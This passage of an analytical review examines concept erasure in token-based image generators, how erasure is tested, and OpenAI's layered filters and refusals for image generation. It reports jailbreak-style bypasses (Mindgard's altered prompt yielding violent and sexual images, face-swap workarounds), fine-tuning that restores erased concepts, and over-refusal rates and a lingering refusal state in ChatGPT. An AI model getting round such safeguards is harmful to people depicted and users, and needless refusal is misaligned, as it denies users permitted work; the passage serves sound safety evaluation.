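Indirect prompts evoke the concept without naming it, so they test whether the model still associates other words or descriptions with it. Some models misunderstand these prompts, and their failure to depict the concept can be mistaken for successful erasure.

Fan and colleagues tested EAR on Janus-Pro with 1,539 such prompts from a collection called Six-CD. The number that produced nudity fell from 888 before the edit to 382 afterwards, or 24.8% of all the prompts. The 651 prompts that didn't produce nudity even before the edit lower that rate, however well the edit works. The 382 equal 43% of the 888 that originally produced nudity.

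Some of the 651 probably failed because Janus-Pro produced its stock picture of a blue sky and a dark silhouette, sometimes with faint shapes like written characters in the sky. The prompts that led to this picture often contained a marker for the start of a text. Fan and colleagues suggest that the marker splits the prompt in two and causes the model to process only one part. Rare words also led to the picture. For example, a term for erotic and grotesque art produces explicit images in Stable Diffusion but produced only the sky and silhouette in Janus-Pro.

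A nudity detector finds nothing in the silhouette that the model falls back on when it fails to interpret a prompt, so an edit can seem to work just by making silhouettes more common. Suppose the unmodified model produces the silhouette for 20% of prompts and nudity for 60% of the rest, a detection rate of 48%. If an edit only raises the silhouette's share to 40%, the detection rate falls to 36%, even though the model still produces nudity for 60% of the remaining prompts.

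A tester can catch this by comparing the pictures with one another, since the fallback pictures look alike even when their prompts differ. The tester can then leave those prompts out of both rates. Fan and colleagues don't report how often the silhouette appeared, so readers can't correct the published figures for it.

### Adversarial prompts from published sets

Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion are adversarial benchmarks built to test diffusion models. Zhong and colleagues used both on Infinity because they knew of no adversarial benchmark for next-scale generators. If an edited model fails on these benchmarks, someone can get around the edit with material that is already public.

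A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, especially on MMA-Diffusion. Its prompts produced nudity in only 19% to 24% of cases on the unmodified Janus-Pro, Liquid, Infinity and Emu3-Gen, so about four in five were harmless before any edit. S-VARE lowered Infinity's rate to 3.5%, but most of the prompts that produced no nudity after the edit had produced none before it. Ring-A-Bell's prompts transfer better, with rates between 56% and 92% on the same unmodified models.

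A harder test is an adaptive attack, in which the tester searches for prompts that make the edited model generate the erased concept. Shakibania and colleagues leave this to future work, along with hidden triggers that an attacker might plant in a model before its developer erases the concept. Neither Fan and colleagues nor Zhong and colleagues report an adaptive attack on their own edits. The low rates for EAR, S-VARE and Obliviate on published prompt sets are therefore evidence only about those prompts, and it is unknown how the edits would hold up against a persistent attacker.

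### Unrelated prompts

A model may stop producing nudity simply because erasure has broken it. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) had to drop an erasure method called SDD from one of their tests on Stable Diffusion because using it to remove unsafe content had damaged the model's ability to generate any images.

The damage can also be narrower and easier to miss. For example, a model that doesn't draw people will pass every nudity test. *ActErase* (2026), which erases concepts from diffusion models by changing activations, reports that the model almost stopped generating people when the method removed several concepts at once, compared with removing nudity alone.

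S-VARE's results on Infinity do not rule out a milder form of this problem. On direct prompts, detections of sensitive body parts fell by 97%, while detections of ordinary parts, such as feet, fell by 49%. On the I2P prompts, the two reductions were much closer, at 73% and 65%. Clothing explains some of the drop in ordinary parts, but detections would also fall if the edited model drew fewer people or drew them less clearly. Counting the pictures that still contain a person would help separate these explanations.

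The choice of prompts matters for FID and CLIP scores too. *ActErase* points out that these scores can't distinguish intended removal from damage on I2P prompts, because a successful edit is supposed to change those images. Ordinary captions avoid this ambiguity, but averaging over thousands of them hides damage to closely related concepts. Prompts for those concepts, such as swimwear for nudity or a plain red can for Coca-Cola, would show that damage.

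### Several concepts at once

Operators rarely want to remove just one thing, and edits that work separately can interfere with each other. *Forget-It-All* (2026) uses a convenient test design for this. It takes Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised object classes, erases some of them, keeps the others and measures both groups. It then combines the accuracy on the preserved classes, $P$, with the forgetting rate $R = 1 - F$, where $F$ is the accuracy on the erased classes:

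$$\text{score} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

This harmonic mean penalises one-sided results. For example, UCE on Infinity kept recognition of other objects at 71.2% but left recognition of churches, the target, at 92.8%. $R$ is therefore 0.072 and the score is 0.13, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.39. However, the formula counts anything the model couldn't draw before the edit as forgotten, so unmodified Infinity would score 0.82 for erasing French horns.

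Obliviate and S-VARE each erased several object classes at once, with very different results. The last column gives S-VARE's mean rate for the same classes when Zhong and colleagues erased them one at a time.

| Classes erased together | Obliviate on Janus-Pro | S-VARE on Infinity | S-VARE, same classes erased separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 0% | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 12.2% | not reported | not compared |
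| 4 | 25.1% | not reported | not compared |
| 5 | 47.6% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| 10 | not reported | 3.7% | 2.5% |

Shakibania and colleagues merged the LoRA adapters of separate Obliviate edits, and they call the results preliminary. If merging averages the adapters, each of five edits acts at a fifth of its strength. If merging adds them up, each edit operates in a model that the other four have changed. Zhong and colleagues describe erasing the classes simultaneously, which suggests a single training run that could balance them against one another. The difference in results therefore doesn't establish that concepts are easier to erase from Infinity than from Janus-Pro, or that S-VARE's loss scales better than Obliviate's. A fair comparison would train Obliviate on all five classes in one run.

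The models, test prompts and order of classes also differ. Obliviate's series begins with the tench, a fish, and S-VARE's with the cassette player. S-VARE's nearly flat results are partly due to that order, since the springer and the French horn, which Infinity seldom drew recognisably, are added only when the series goes from five classes to ten. Erasing classes together worsens the results only slightly compared with erasing them separately, by 0.6 points at five classes and 1.2 at ten.

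Erasing all ten Imagenette classes leaves none for testing preservation. The evidence on side effects is a rise in FID from 32.4 with one class erased to 34.2 with all ten, and a drop in CLIP score from 31.7 to 30.8. Erasing five classes and keeping five, as *Forget-It-All* does, would have shown how erasure affected the remaining objects.

### Do erased concepts come back?

A model can pass all these tests right after the edit and fail them after a later update. Suriyakumar and colleagues showed this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven erasure methods. In one test, they erased 100 celebrities and then fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities, as a developer might do to improve it. They did not choose these pictures to restore the erased celebrities.

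The table shows how often the erased concept appeared before and after this fine-tuning for four of the methods. EraseDiff, like ESD, removes concepts by fine-tuning.

| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
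| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

Removing a concept well at first did not keep it from returning after fine-tuning. EraseDiff had removed the objects almost perfectly, but fine-tuning brought them back almost completely. UCE resisted fine-tuning best, although its stability on unsafe content is little evidence of erasure, since 65% of the prompts still produced such content before the fine-tuning.

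Erased objects also appeared in images generated from prompts that did not mention them. In one example, a prompt for an aeroplane produced a car, although cars were supposed to have been erased and aeroplanes kept. ESD, UCE, MACE and SDD all showed this problem on at least one task. If a model is trained further after erasure, testers should therefore also check for the erased concept in images from unrelated prompts.

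Suriyakumar and colleagues also analysed a simplified, linear diffusion model. They proved that in this model an erased concept returns to some degree whenever the weight changes from new training overlap with the directions that the edit had suppressed. The idea doesn't obviously depend on a U-Net, but the proof doesn't cover a transformer that predicts tokens.

UCE's resistance did not extend to training aimed at the erased concept. In *Erased or Dormant?* (2025), light fine-tuning brought back concepts that UCE and ESD had removed from Stable Diffusion, and the resulting images had high visual quality. The results probably differ because UCE mainly redirects particular words. Training on pictures of other people would do little to change how the model handles those words, while training on pictures captioned with the erased name would change it directly.

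The latest follow-up, *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, measures how quickly this happens. The experiment involved deliberately retraining six erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Van Gogh pictures, with new LoRA matrices, while the erased weights stayed frozen. After 100 steps, AdvUnlearn, a method that trains against adversarial prompts, still suppressed the style in 72.5% of test images, down from 92% before retraining. ESD, UCE and two other methods suppressed it in only 1.5% to 18.5%. The rate for CeFlune, the paper's own method, fell from 99% to 6.5% after 50 steps and to zero after 100. The paper presents this quick reversal as potentially useful for a developer who no longer needs the erasure.

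Deliberate retraining shows how little training it takes to restore a concept, but it is weaker evidence that the concept had stayed in the model, because the training pictures could have taught the style afresh. The speed suggests that they didn't have to, since the model saw one picture per step and so at most 100 of the 2,000 available. A control would settle the point, such as the same 100 steps on an invented style that Stable Diffusion had never learned. The celebrity test needs no such control, because its training pictures didn't show the people the model could generate again.

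The papers on EAR, S-VARE and Obliviate report no retraining test of either kind. A researcher could run a simple one by fine-tuning an erased Janus-Pro on ordinary captioned pictures and repeating the direct prompts at intervals. Obliviate would be interesting to test because it borrows ESD's negative guidance, and ESD was among the least durable methods on Stable Diffusion. A developer who releases the model has to merge Obliviate's LoRA matrices into the weights, because anyone who receives them as a separate file can leave them out.

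### What unified models need in addition

An edit to a unified model can cause failures that text-to-image prompts never reach.

Erasing a concept may leave the model unable to recognise it in a photograph, which the POPE test on Janus-Pro didn't check. A tester could show the edited model photographs of an erased class and ask what they contain. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) describes a safeguard that relies on a unified model to sort its own pictures into safe and harmful ones. This would stop working if erasure left the model unable to recognise nudity. Using the edited model to check its own erasure would also be unreliable, because a failure to recognise the concept would count as successful removal.

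A model that can't describe a Coca-Cola logo may still be able to draw one, so asking it to describe the concept from memory is no substitute for either test. Aerni and colleagues had ChatGPT-5 draw nine well-known film posters and, separately, describe them in words. The drawings failed about 6% of the requirements on a checklist, and the descriptions failed 45%. The researchers then trained Janus-Pro and another open model, Harmon, to draw 600 invented people by name. Both learned to draw the right hair, eyes and accessories, but did little better than guessing when asked about these features in text.

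Erasure can also reduce a model's ability to follow complex prompts. Shakibania and colleagues measured this with GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the combination of objects that the prompt describes. As they erased more classes from Janus-Pro, the model's GenEval score dropped from 79.4 to about 74 or 75. FID, the CLIP score and POPE barely changed, so the loss would not have been visible from those three measures alone.

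Finally, a user may supply a picture and ask the model to edit it. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) notes that I2P and similar sets mainly test generation from text and can't evaluate generation from a supplied picture. One useful test is to ask the model to add the erased concept to a harmless picture. Another is to supply a picture that already contains the concept, such as a photograph of a Coca-Cola can, and ask for a change to something else, such as the colour of the table. This prompt never mentions the logo, so an erasure method that depends on the prompt's wording may have no effect.

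In the second case, the operator has to decide beforehand whether to keep the logo, for faithful editing, or remove it, for thorough erasure. *Differential Vector Erasure* shows example images in which its steering method for flow-matching models removes concepts already present in the source. The papers on EAR, S-VARE and Obliviate report no editing tests, but the methods' training gives some reason to expect different results. S-VARE learned only from visual prefixes without the concept, whereas Obliviate learned from prefixes that contained it and might handle a half-finished logo better. But Janus-Pro reads supplied pictures through a separate encoder, so even Obliviate's training didn't cover pictures supplied this way.

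### How detector errors change the result

All these rates depend on a classifier that makes mistakes. Suppose a detector flags 3% of an erased model's images and is known to flag 1% of images without the concept. If it catches a share $s$ of the real cases, the true rate $p$ follows from

$$0.03 = s\,p + 0.01\,(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{0.03 - 0.01}{s - 0.01}.$$

The implied true rate is 2.5% if the detector catches 80% of real cases and 4.1% if it catches only 50%. With the 80% detector, 10,000 images would contain about 250 real cases, of which it would find about 200 and miss 50. It would also flag nearly 100 harmless images.

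Erasure can change how often the detector catches the concept when it is present. A classifier that reliably finds a complete logo may miss a smeared half-logo left after an edit. If it catches 80% of logos before the edit but only 50% after, comparing detections before and after exaggerates the improvement.

A detector's false alarms can also make an edit look less effective than it is. Zhong and colleagues tested the removal of Van Gogh's style partly with requests for oil paintings, and note that their style detector sometimes attributed the results to a specific artist. Some of the 8.2% still detected after S-VARE's edit may therefore be ordinary oil paintings. Running the detector on oil paintings that imitate no particular artist would estimate the false-alarm rate.

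Small test sets also add uncertainty. Obliviate's result for Janus-Pro on Ring-A-Bell was probably one flagged picture out of 95, which is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of nearly 6%.

When several judges check the same pictures, their agreement helps separate real cases from mistakes. Shakibania and colleagues report results separately for the three models that voted in the Coca-Cola test. For the 556 pictures from Janus-Pro after Obliviate's edit, the percentages correspond to 21 flags from LLaVA, 23 from Phi and none from Qwen, and only one picture was flagged by two judges. If LLaVA and Phi had flagged that many pictures at random, they would also have overlapped on about one, so most of these flags look like false alarms.

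On Liquid, by contrast, the two judges agreed more often than chance would predict. LLaVA flagged 71 images and Phi flagged 73. By chance, both would have flagged about nine of the same images, but they agreed on at least 24. Some logos probably did survive, unless both judges make the same mistake, such as taking any red can for Coca-Cola.

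## The filters and refusals that closed providers use, and why

The methods described so far act on the generator itself. A company that runs its generator as a hosted service can also filter prompts and finished pictures, which is mainly how OpenAI protects image generation in ChatGPT. Its system cards, the safety documents it publishes alongside new models, report how often these checks fail. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the model launched in March 2025 as autoregressive, unlike the earlier DALL·E series, so the case is relevant to token-based generators. The cards for two of its successors, Images 2.0 and 2.5, don't explain how those models generate a picture.

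### How ChatGPT checks a request

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes three points at which the system can stop a user who uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks ChatGPT to remove her clothes.

Before the image generator receives anything, a language model checks requests against OpenAI's policies and refuses any that break them. In the GPT-4o version, the chat model did this itself, since its safety training let it decline to call the image tool.

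If the request gets through, a separate monitor checks all the text and images before they reach the generator. OpenAI calls this monitor a safety reasoning model and trained it to reason about OpenAI's policies and the intent behind a prompt. The system also analyses the photograph and the instruction together to catch malicious edits, which is necessary here because the photograph alone is harmless.

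The generator then produces a picture, which the monitor also checks. If the monitor finds a violation, the user receives no image. For biological risks, automated systems and human reviewers also look for patterns of misuse after the conversation, and OpenAI suspends some of the accounts involved.

Developers who use the models through OpenAI's API can adjust the filtering. The API reference lists a moderation setting with two values, "auto" (the default) and "low", which filters less. Some checks remain active at "low". In a forum post titled *API Issue*, a developer using "low" reports a blocked request, for which the error message gave the stage as "output" and the category as "sexual".

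### What the failure rates count

OpenAI launched Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026). Like Images 2.5, it comes in two versions, the more detailed Sunburst and the faster Flare. The figures for Images 2.6 below come from Arab 48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), a news report on the model's system card. The other figures come from OpenAI's own documents, including its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026).

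| Model | Test | Violating output that no check stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Images 2.6, November 2026 | 3,077 prompts designed to provoke violations | 1.72% (Sunburst), 2.14% (Flare) |
| Images 2.5, September 2026 | Prompts designed to provoke violations | 1.09% (Sunburst), 1.41% (Flare), 1.64% (Images 2.0, for comparison) |
| Images 2.0, April 2026 | 3,112 images in instant mode and 6,944 in thinking mode, from prompts designed to provoke violations | 0.87% (instant), 0.84% (thinking) |
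| GPT-4o, March 2025 | Conversations in which human testers tried to get around the safeguards | 2.9% |

These percentages don't form a trend. Images 2.0 scored 0.87% in its own card and 1.64% in September, when OpenAI used it as the baseline for Images 2.5. The prompts, the grading or the filters may have changed in between. Images 2.6 has higher rates than Images 2.5 in the table, but Arab 48 reports that OpenAI found no statistically significant overall difference between them. The rates also don't show how often ordinary users receive violating images, because OpenAI chose prompts meant to elicit violations.

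The rates also leave out false alarms, so a system that refused every request would score zero. The GPT-4o addendum does report an over-refusal rate, which measures how often the system refuses requests that OpenAI's policies allow. In the human testers' conversations, blocking of prompts and finished images left a violation rate of 4.5% and an over-refusal rate of 5.9%. Refusals by the chat model lowered the violation rate to 2.9% but raised over-refusal to 14.4%. For violent, abusive and hateful imagery, over-refusal rose from 8.3% to 20.5%. The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 give no over-refusal rates, so they don't show whether later versions balance the two better.

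A third test in the addendum used prompts meant to reflect real use. The chat model's refusals made almost no difference, lowering violations from 7.1% to 6.8% and raising over-refusal from 0.4% to 0.7%. Oddly, these prompts led to more violations than deliberate attacks did, and OpenAI doesn't explain why.

The Images 2.5 card reports that 83.1% of the prompts for violence and gore led to a safe picture from Sunburst, and the safeguards blocked 16.3%. For sexual content, only 10.4% led to a safe picture and the safeguards blocked 89.1%. The card's definition of "blocked" leaves open whether the generator had produced a violating picture each time or the system had stopped the prompt earlier. Either way, blocking protects users from sexual images much more often than the generator does by turning such prompts into something harmless.

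Some of these results rest on very few pictures. The sexual-content percentages are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, so Sunburst's failure rate of 0.52% would be one picture and the 2.07% for Images 2.0 would be four. The zero for extremism is consistent with a set of 39 prompts.

### What OpenAI does to the weights

The card for Images 2.0 is the most useful for separating the generator's behaviour from the filters around it. OpenAI let the model generate images from the hostile prompts, and an automated grader judged each image by the consensus of ten judgements. OpenAI then measured how many of the violating images each check would have caught. Thinking mode lets the model reason and use tools such as web search before making the image.

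| Images 2.0 | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images that violated policy | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Share of those that the image check caught | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share of those that the prompt check caught | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share of those that at least one check caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |

The two checks complement each other well. In instant mode, the image check missed 87 violating pictures, and the prompt check caught 60 of them, or 69%. The prompt check caught 77% of all violating pictures, so pictures that one check misses are only slightly more likely to get past the other.

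In thinking mode, OpenAI also relies on training. It attributes the drop from 22.0% to 6.7% to Safe Completions, a technique that trains the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe ones. This training changes the thinking model's weights, but the card doesn't state whether OpenAI also changed the part that draws the picture. A thinking model that rewrites requests could produce the same drop even if the image generator kept its full abilities.

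This training barely changed the final result, because the filters caught a smaller share of the violations that remained. About 0.84% of thinking-mode images were violations that both checks missed, compared with 0.87% in instant mode. If the filters had caught 96.1% in both modes, the thinking-mode figure would have been about 0.26%. Requests subtle enough to get past the trained model are probably also harder for the filters to recognise. Safety training and filters can therefore stop some of the same violations, so adding their separate benefits would overstate the protection.

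OpenAI also filters training data, which affects the model's weights from the start. For Images 2.5, OpenAI says it uses safety classifiers to prevent or reduce the use of harmful material in training, including sexual content involving minors. It gives no figures for how much of this material the filters remove or how the model would behave without them. Filtering training data doesn't always prevent unwanted output, since Stable Diffusion 2.0 still produced nudity in the ESD tests despite its filtered training data.

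The GPT-4o addendum and the cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 neither mention concept erasure nor rule it out. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, from 2023, lists ChatGPT refusals, prompt classifiers and improvements "at the model layer", a phrase that could cover many kinds of training.

The documents show, though, that the models could still generate some concepts. The GPT-4o addendum acknowledges that the model can imitate some artists when a prompt names them, and that it can draw many public figures from a text prompt alone. OpenAI added a refusal for requests to imitate living artists but mostly allowed images of public figures. Images 2.0 in instant mode produced violating images for 22.0% of hostile prompts, so it had not lost the concepts in question either.

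The premise that closed providers rely on classifiers is roughly right for OpenAI, though its classifiers now include a language model and a multimodal model that reason about written policies. OpenAI also uses data filtering and trained refusals, neither of which is a filter on requests or pictures.

OpenAI's practice is also a poor guide to what other companies do. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) reports an outside test of Google's Nano Banana Pro and a competitor, Seedream 4.5. The study's website, *A Safety Report*, gives safe rates of 52% for Nano Banana Pro and 40% for Seedream on T2ISafety, a benchmark for image generators. Judging from the outputs, the testers believe that Google's system quietly modifies prompts to get safer pictures, while Seedream's either blocks a request or lets harmful content through.

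### Why filter instead of erase?

OpenAI's system cards set out policies that would be hard to enforce by erasing a concept, and the way the service works suggests other reasons to use filters instead. The cards never compare the two approaches.

OpenAI says its policy depends on context. The GPT-4o addendum allows hateful symbols in critical, educational or neutral settings, provided the picture doesn't clearly praise an extremist agenda. It also generally allows violence in artistic or fictional scenes. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, OpenAI's head of model behaviour describes the launch of GPT-4o's image generator as part of a shift from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise focus on real-world harm. Erasure resembles a blanket refusal because the generator loses the concept for every purpose, so one that had lost the swastika couldn't draw it for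 a history lesson.

OpenAI's rule on living artists is also easier to apply through refusals than through erasure. A picture doesn't show whether its artist is alive, so there is no visual concept of "living artist" to erase. A developer could erase living artists by name, but UCE broke Stable Diffusion when the list reached 500. A refusal only requires recognising the name. OpenAI calls the rule a conservative choice while it learns how artists use the tool, so it may also want to be able to reverse the rule.

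OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) also describes automatically moving users identified as under 18 to a more protected version of ChatGPT. The GPT-4o addendum adds stricter rules on self-harm and extremist content for the same group. Such age-based rules favour filters, though this is an inference. A provider that served minors a separate, erased copy of the generator would have to maintain and test two models. Differences between national laws would favour filters for the same reason, although the GPT-4o addendum and the cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 mention no rules that vary by country.

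Whether an image edit is harmful may depend on who is in the picture. When GPT-4o image generation launched, OpenAI let users request photorealistic pictures of invented children, subject to its other policies, but did not let them edit realistic photographs of children. Erasing the concept "child" would have removed both uses. Adults are at risk too. In early 2026, users of xAI's Grok had it make sexualised edits of pictures of real people. Erasing nudity would stop the most explicit edits, but an edit that puts a stranger in a bikini can be abusive even though neither the person nor the bikini is an unwanted concept.

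OpenAI enforces the rule on children with a classifier that sorts uploads into photorealistic adults, photorealistic children and everything else. On a test set of close to 4,000 images, it recognised 97% of the photorealistic children, but about 270 of the 1,350 images it labelled as photorealistic children (20%) were not. It recognised only 77.6% of the photorealistic adults. OpenAI tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children, so some adults can't edit pictures of themselves. The company can change how cautious the classifier is by moving a threshold, which is much easier than changing what a generator has learned.

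OpenAI probably uses a separate monitor partly because it is easier to update than the generator, though it doesn't give this as a reason. It says it plans to adjust its policies as it learns how people use the tool. An expert on biological weapons found that a few infographics generated by Images 2.0 were accurate enough to help a novice with harmful tasks. In response, OpenAI wrote a version of its biological-risk policy for images, which the monitor applies to everything that enters or leaves the generator. OpenAI sometimes has to retrain the monitor, but doing so doesn't put the quality of the pictures at risk.

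The risk of side effects may be another reason not to edit the generator, though this is again an inference. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as embedded deep in the architecture of a model that also handles other kinds of input and output and uses everything it knows to make pictures. Editing such a model could have side effects, as Obliviate's merged edits did on Janus-Pro. OpenAI hasn't published a comparable experiment on its own models.

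Finally, users can try to fool a hosted service's filters but can't delete them. This too is an inference, but it follows directly from how such a service works, because users send requests to OpenAI's computers and get pictures back.

Unlike OpenAI, Black Forest Labs can't rely on filters outside the model for FLUX.2, because people who run it on their own computers can remove them. The company therefore says its safety work includes changes to the weights, which can't be undone by deleting a few lines of code. Further training could still undo them, as it did several erasure methods on Stable Diffusion. OpenAI doesn't have this problem as long as its weights stay private. If they leaked, whoever obtained them would have the generator without the monitor. That generator produced violations for 22.0% of hostile prompts, though a successor's rate could differ.

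### The case against relying on filters

A filter leaves the harmful ability in place, so every new way around the filter exposes it again. *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, describes an example from 2026. Researchers at the British security company Mindgard slightly altered a popular prompt for humorous pictures, and ChatGPT then produced graphic violence and sexualised images, although the prompt didn't specify what the pictures should show.

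The prompt was hard to catch with a check on requests because its wording was innocent and named no concept to detect. The problem was visible in the finished pictures, which still reached the researchers, so the check on outputs must have failed too.

Mindgard reported the problem to OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply. Its researchers believe that someone then tried to block the prompt, but that the block was easy to get around. OpenAI added more safeguards against this type of prompt after the BBC contacted it, but the prompt still produced disturbing pictures with further small changes. Something similar happened when Mindgard found earlier that ChatGPT would put real people's faces on nude bodies. OpenAI said it had fixed that problem, but the researchers showed the BBC a new image they had made another way.

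Obliviate's weak results on gore suggest that erasure might not have done better. But an erasure method that worked would have limited the damage from a prompt nobody had anticipated, because the model would have retained less of the erased concept.

Even rare failures matter when a provider produces images at a large scale. CIOL cites OpenAI's figure of about 4 billion images a week across its services. If one in a million violated policy and passed every check, users would receive 4,000 such images a week. The true rate is unknown because the published tests use hostile prompts rather than typical ones.

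New features also allow violations that existing checks weren't built to catch. Images 2.6 can produce short animations (GIFs), whose movement or frame order can break the rules even if each frame is acceptable. Arab 48 reports that OpenAI added restrictions for animations, some stricter than those for still pictures, and that the company admits violations involving motion remain hard to detect.

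Filters can also hinder harmless requests. *The Violation State* (DeVilling, 2025) documents a repeatable effect in which ChatGPT's safety state persists in a conversation after it refuses a request, such as one to remove a watermark from a copyrighted picture. The user may then find it harder to get permitted requests through.

Outsiders often have little evidence about how well the filters work. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five commercial classifiers for previously unseen child abuse material, and argues that their makers have little incentive to publish a rigorous analysis of how they perform. OpenAI checks uploaded pictures with Thorn's Safer, one of the two dominant products. It has since published a model card for its own image classifier in this area, listed among the latest updates on its *Deployment safety* page.

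Only the provider can remove the filters, but it can also loosen them whenever it likes. OpenAI tried to stop DALL·E from making any pictures of public figures, but with GPT-4o it began to allow pictures of adult public figures unless they opt out. The Decoder links OpenAI's more permissive approach to political pressure and to competition from xAI, whose Grok 3 placed almost no restrictions on image generation. A developer can also abandon erasure by going back to the original weights, but a filter setting is easier to change, and people outside the company may not notice the change until the pictures appear.

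## What outsiders can learn about a closed generator's safeguards

Researchers outside a company such as OpenAI or Google can send prompts to its image generator and study the results. They can't switch off the filters or read the weights, and often they can't tell which part of the system turned an unsafe request into a harmless picture. They also don't know for certain what kind of model they are testing, so they can't be sure which erasure methods would apply to it.

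### What the companies have disclosed about their architectures

xAI has given the plainest description. xAI's *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024) calls Aurora, the generator it added to its chatbot Grok, an autoregressive network that predicts the next token in mixed text and image data. The announcement leaves out how Aurora turns its tokens into pixels, and xAI has since released a newer image model.

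Google's older image generator, Imagen, is a diffusion model. The newer one, Nano Banana, is officially called Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. That name links it to a multimodal language model but doesn't show how it produces pixels.

According to heise's *Image generator from GPT-4o*, OpenAI describes GPT-4o's image generation only as autoregressive. But there may be a second stage, judging by a sample picture of a whiteboard on OpenAI's launch page. OpenAI wrote the whiteboard's text into the prompt, including the suggestion to "compose autoregressive prior with a powerful decoder" and the diagram "tokens -> [transformer] -> [diffusion] -> pixels". In such a hybrid, a transformer determines the picture's content and a diffusion model renders it. However, the whiteboard is there to demonstrate handwriting and isn't technical documentation.

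OpenAI has disclosed less about later versions. It declined to say whether Images 2.0 uses diffusion, autoregression or both, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. Neurohive's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* quotes OpenAI's research lead, Boyuan Chen, as saying the architecture was "revamped from scratch". If so, conclusions drawn from GPT-4o's pictures may not hold for later models.

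### Evidence for a diffusion stage in GPT-4o

The best-known outside test comes from Yan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-ImgEval*. They generated 10,000 pictures with a next-scale generator and 10,000 with a generator that has a diffusion stage, using the same prompts for both. They trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart, and it consistently labelled pictures from GPT-4o as diffusion.

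The classifier could give only two answers, and neither was a generator like Janus-Pro, which predicts one token at a time and uses a conventional decoder. The test therefore can't rule that design out. The classifier may also have learned the quirks of two particular generators instead of a general difference between architectures.

Such quirks appear easy to learn. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan, 2026) describes a small network trained to identify which of 27 open and commercial generators made a picture. It was right 95.0% of the time and relied on local, low-level traces that differ between generators. Processing after generation could also leave traces, and Yan and colleagues themselves suspect that GPT-4o sharpens and enlarges its pictures. The network's features grouped related generators together, so the traces carry some information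 about a model's family, but one example of each architecture is too few to make use of that information.

Yan and colleagues also observed that GPT-4o can't return an uploaded picture unchanged, even when told to do nothing to it. They infer that GPT-4o works with continuous vectors instead of visual tokens, because discrete tokenizers usually reconstruct pictures well. *VTBench* (2025), a benchmark of image tokenizers, reports that GPT-4o replaced unreadable text with coherent words when asked to copy it exactly. It attributes this to the influence of a language model and proposes instead that GPT-4o is purely autoregressive, with a strong tokenizer. Copying errors therefore don't establish whether GPT-4o uses visual tokens or continuous vectors.

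GPT-4o probably had a diffusion stage, but OpenAI's diagram is better evidence for it than the classifier. Yan and colleagues acknowledge they don't know the exact architecture and offer four candidates.

### Why decoder-only results may not apply to a hybrid

*BLIP3-o* (2025) describes an open hybrid in which the transformer produces continuous visual features instead of visual tokens, and a diffusion model turns them into a picture. Its developers chose this design partly because of speculation about GPT-4o, so it isn't independent evidence of how GPT-4o works. It does show which parts of the erasure methods would have to change.

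Obliviate subtracts logits, which continuous features don't have. A researcher could subtract feature vectors instead, but the diffusion model might then receive a vector unlike any it saw in training, with unpredictable results.

ESD could run on the diffusion stage much as it does on Flux, with the transformer's features in place of the text vectors. UCE would be harder to port because it needs a stable vector for "Coca-Cola", and the transformer's features for a Coca-Cola can on a picnic table depend on the whole prompt.

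An edit to either stage could also leave the concept intact in the other. If the transformer no longer responds to "nudity", the diffusion model may still be able to draw it from features of an uploaded photograph. Gao and colleagues' text edits seldom carried over to the pictures, which suggests the same weakness.

### Two generators with the same visible result

Even a tester who knew the architecture couldn't tell from the final pictures how much of the safety comes from the generator. Suppose two companies run the same 100 test prompts. Generator A makes an unsafe picture for 50 of them, and its filter stops 98% of those. Generator B makes an unsafe picture for only 5, and its filter stops 80% of those, so the tester sees one unsafe picture from each company.

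| Unsafe pictures per 100 prompts | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 50 | 5 |
| Shown to the user | 1 | 1 |
| Shown if the filter's catch rate falls by 10 percentage points | 6 | 1.5 |
| Shown without a filter | 50 | 5 |

Users see one unsafe picture with either A or B. If a new kind of request weakens both filters equally, A shows four times as many unsafe pictures as B. If the weights leak, A shows ten times as many as B.

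The number of blocked requests can distinguish A from B only if neither system blocks requests that would have produced a safe picture. A's filter blocks 49 pictures and B's blocks 4. Suppose B's operator also checks prompts in advance, and this check stops 45 of the 95 requests that B would have answered with a safe picture. B now blocks 49 requests, shows 50 safe pictures and shows one unsafe picture, exactly like A. Blocking so many harmless requests would be absurd in ordinary use, but it is quite likely on a test set of prompts that ask for unsafe content, because a prompt check is supposed to stop such requests whatever the generator would have drawn.

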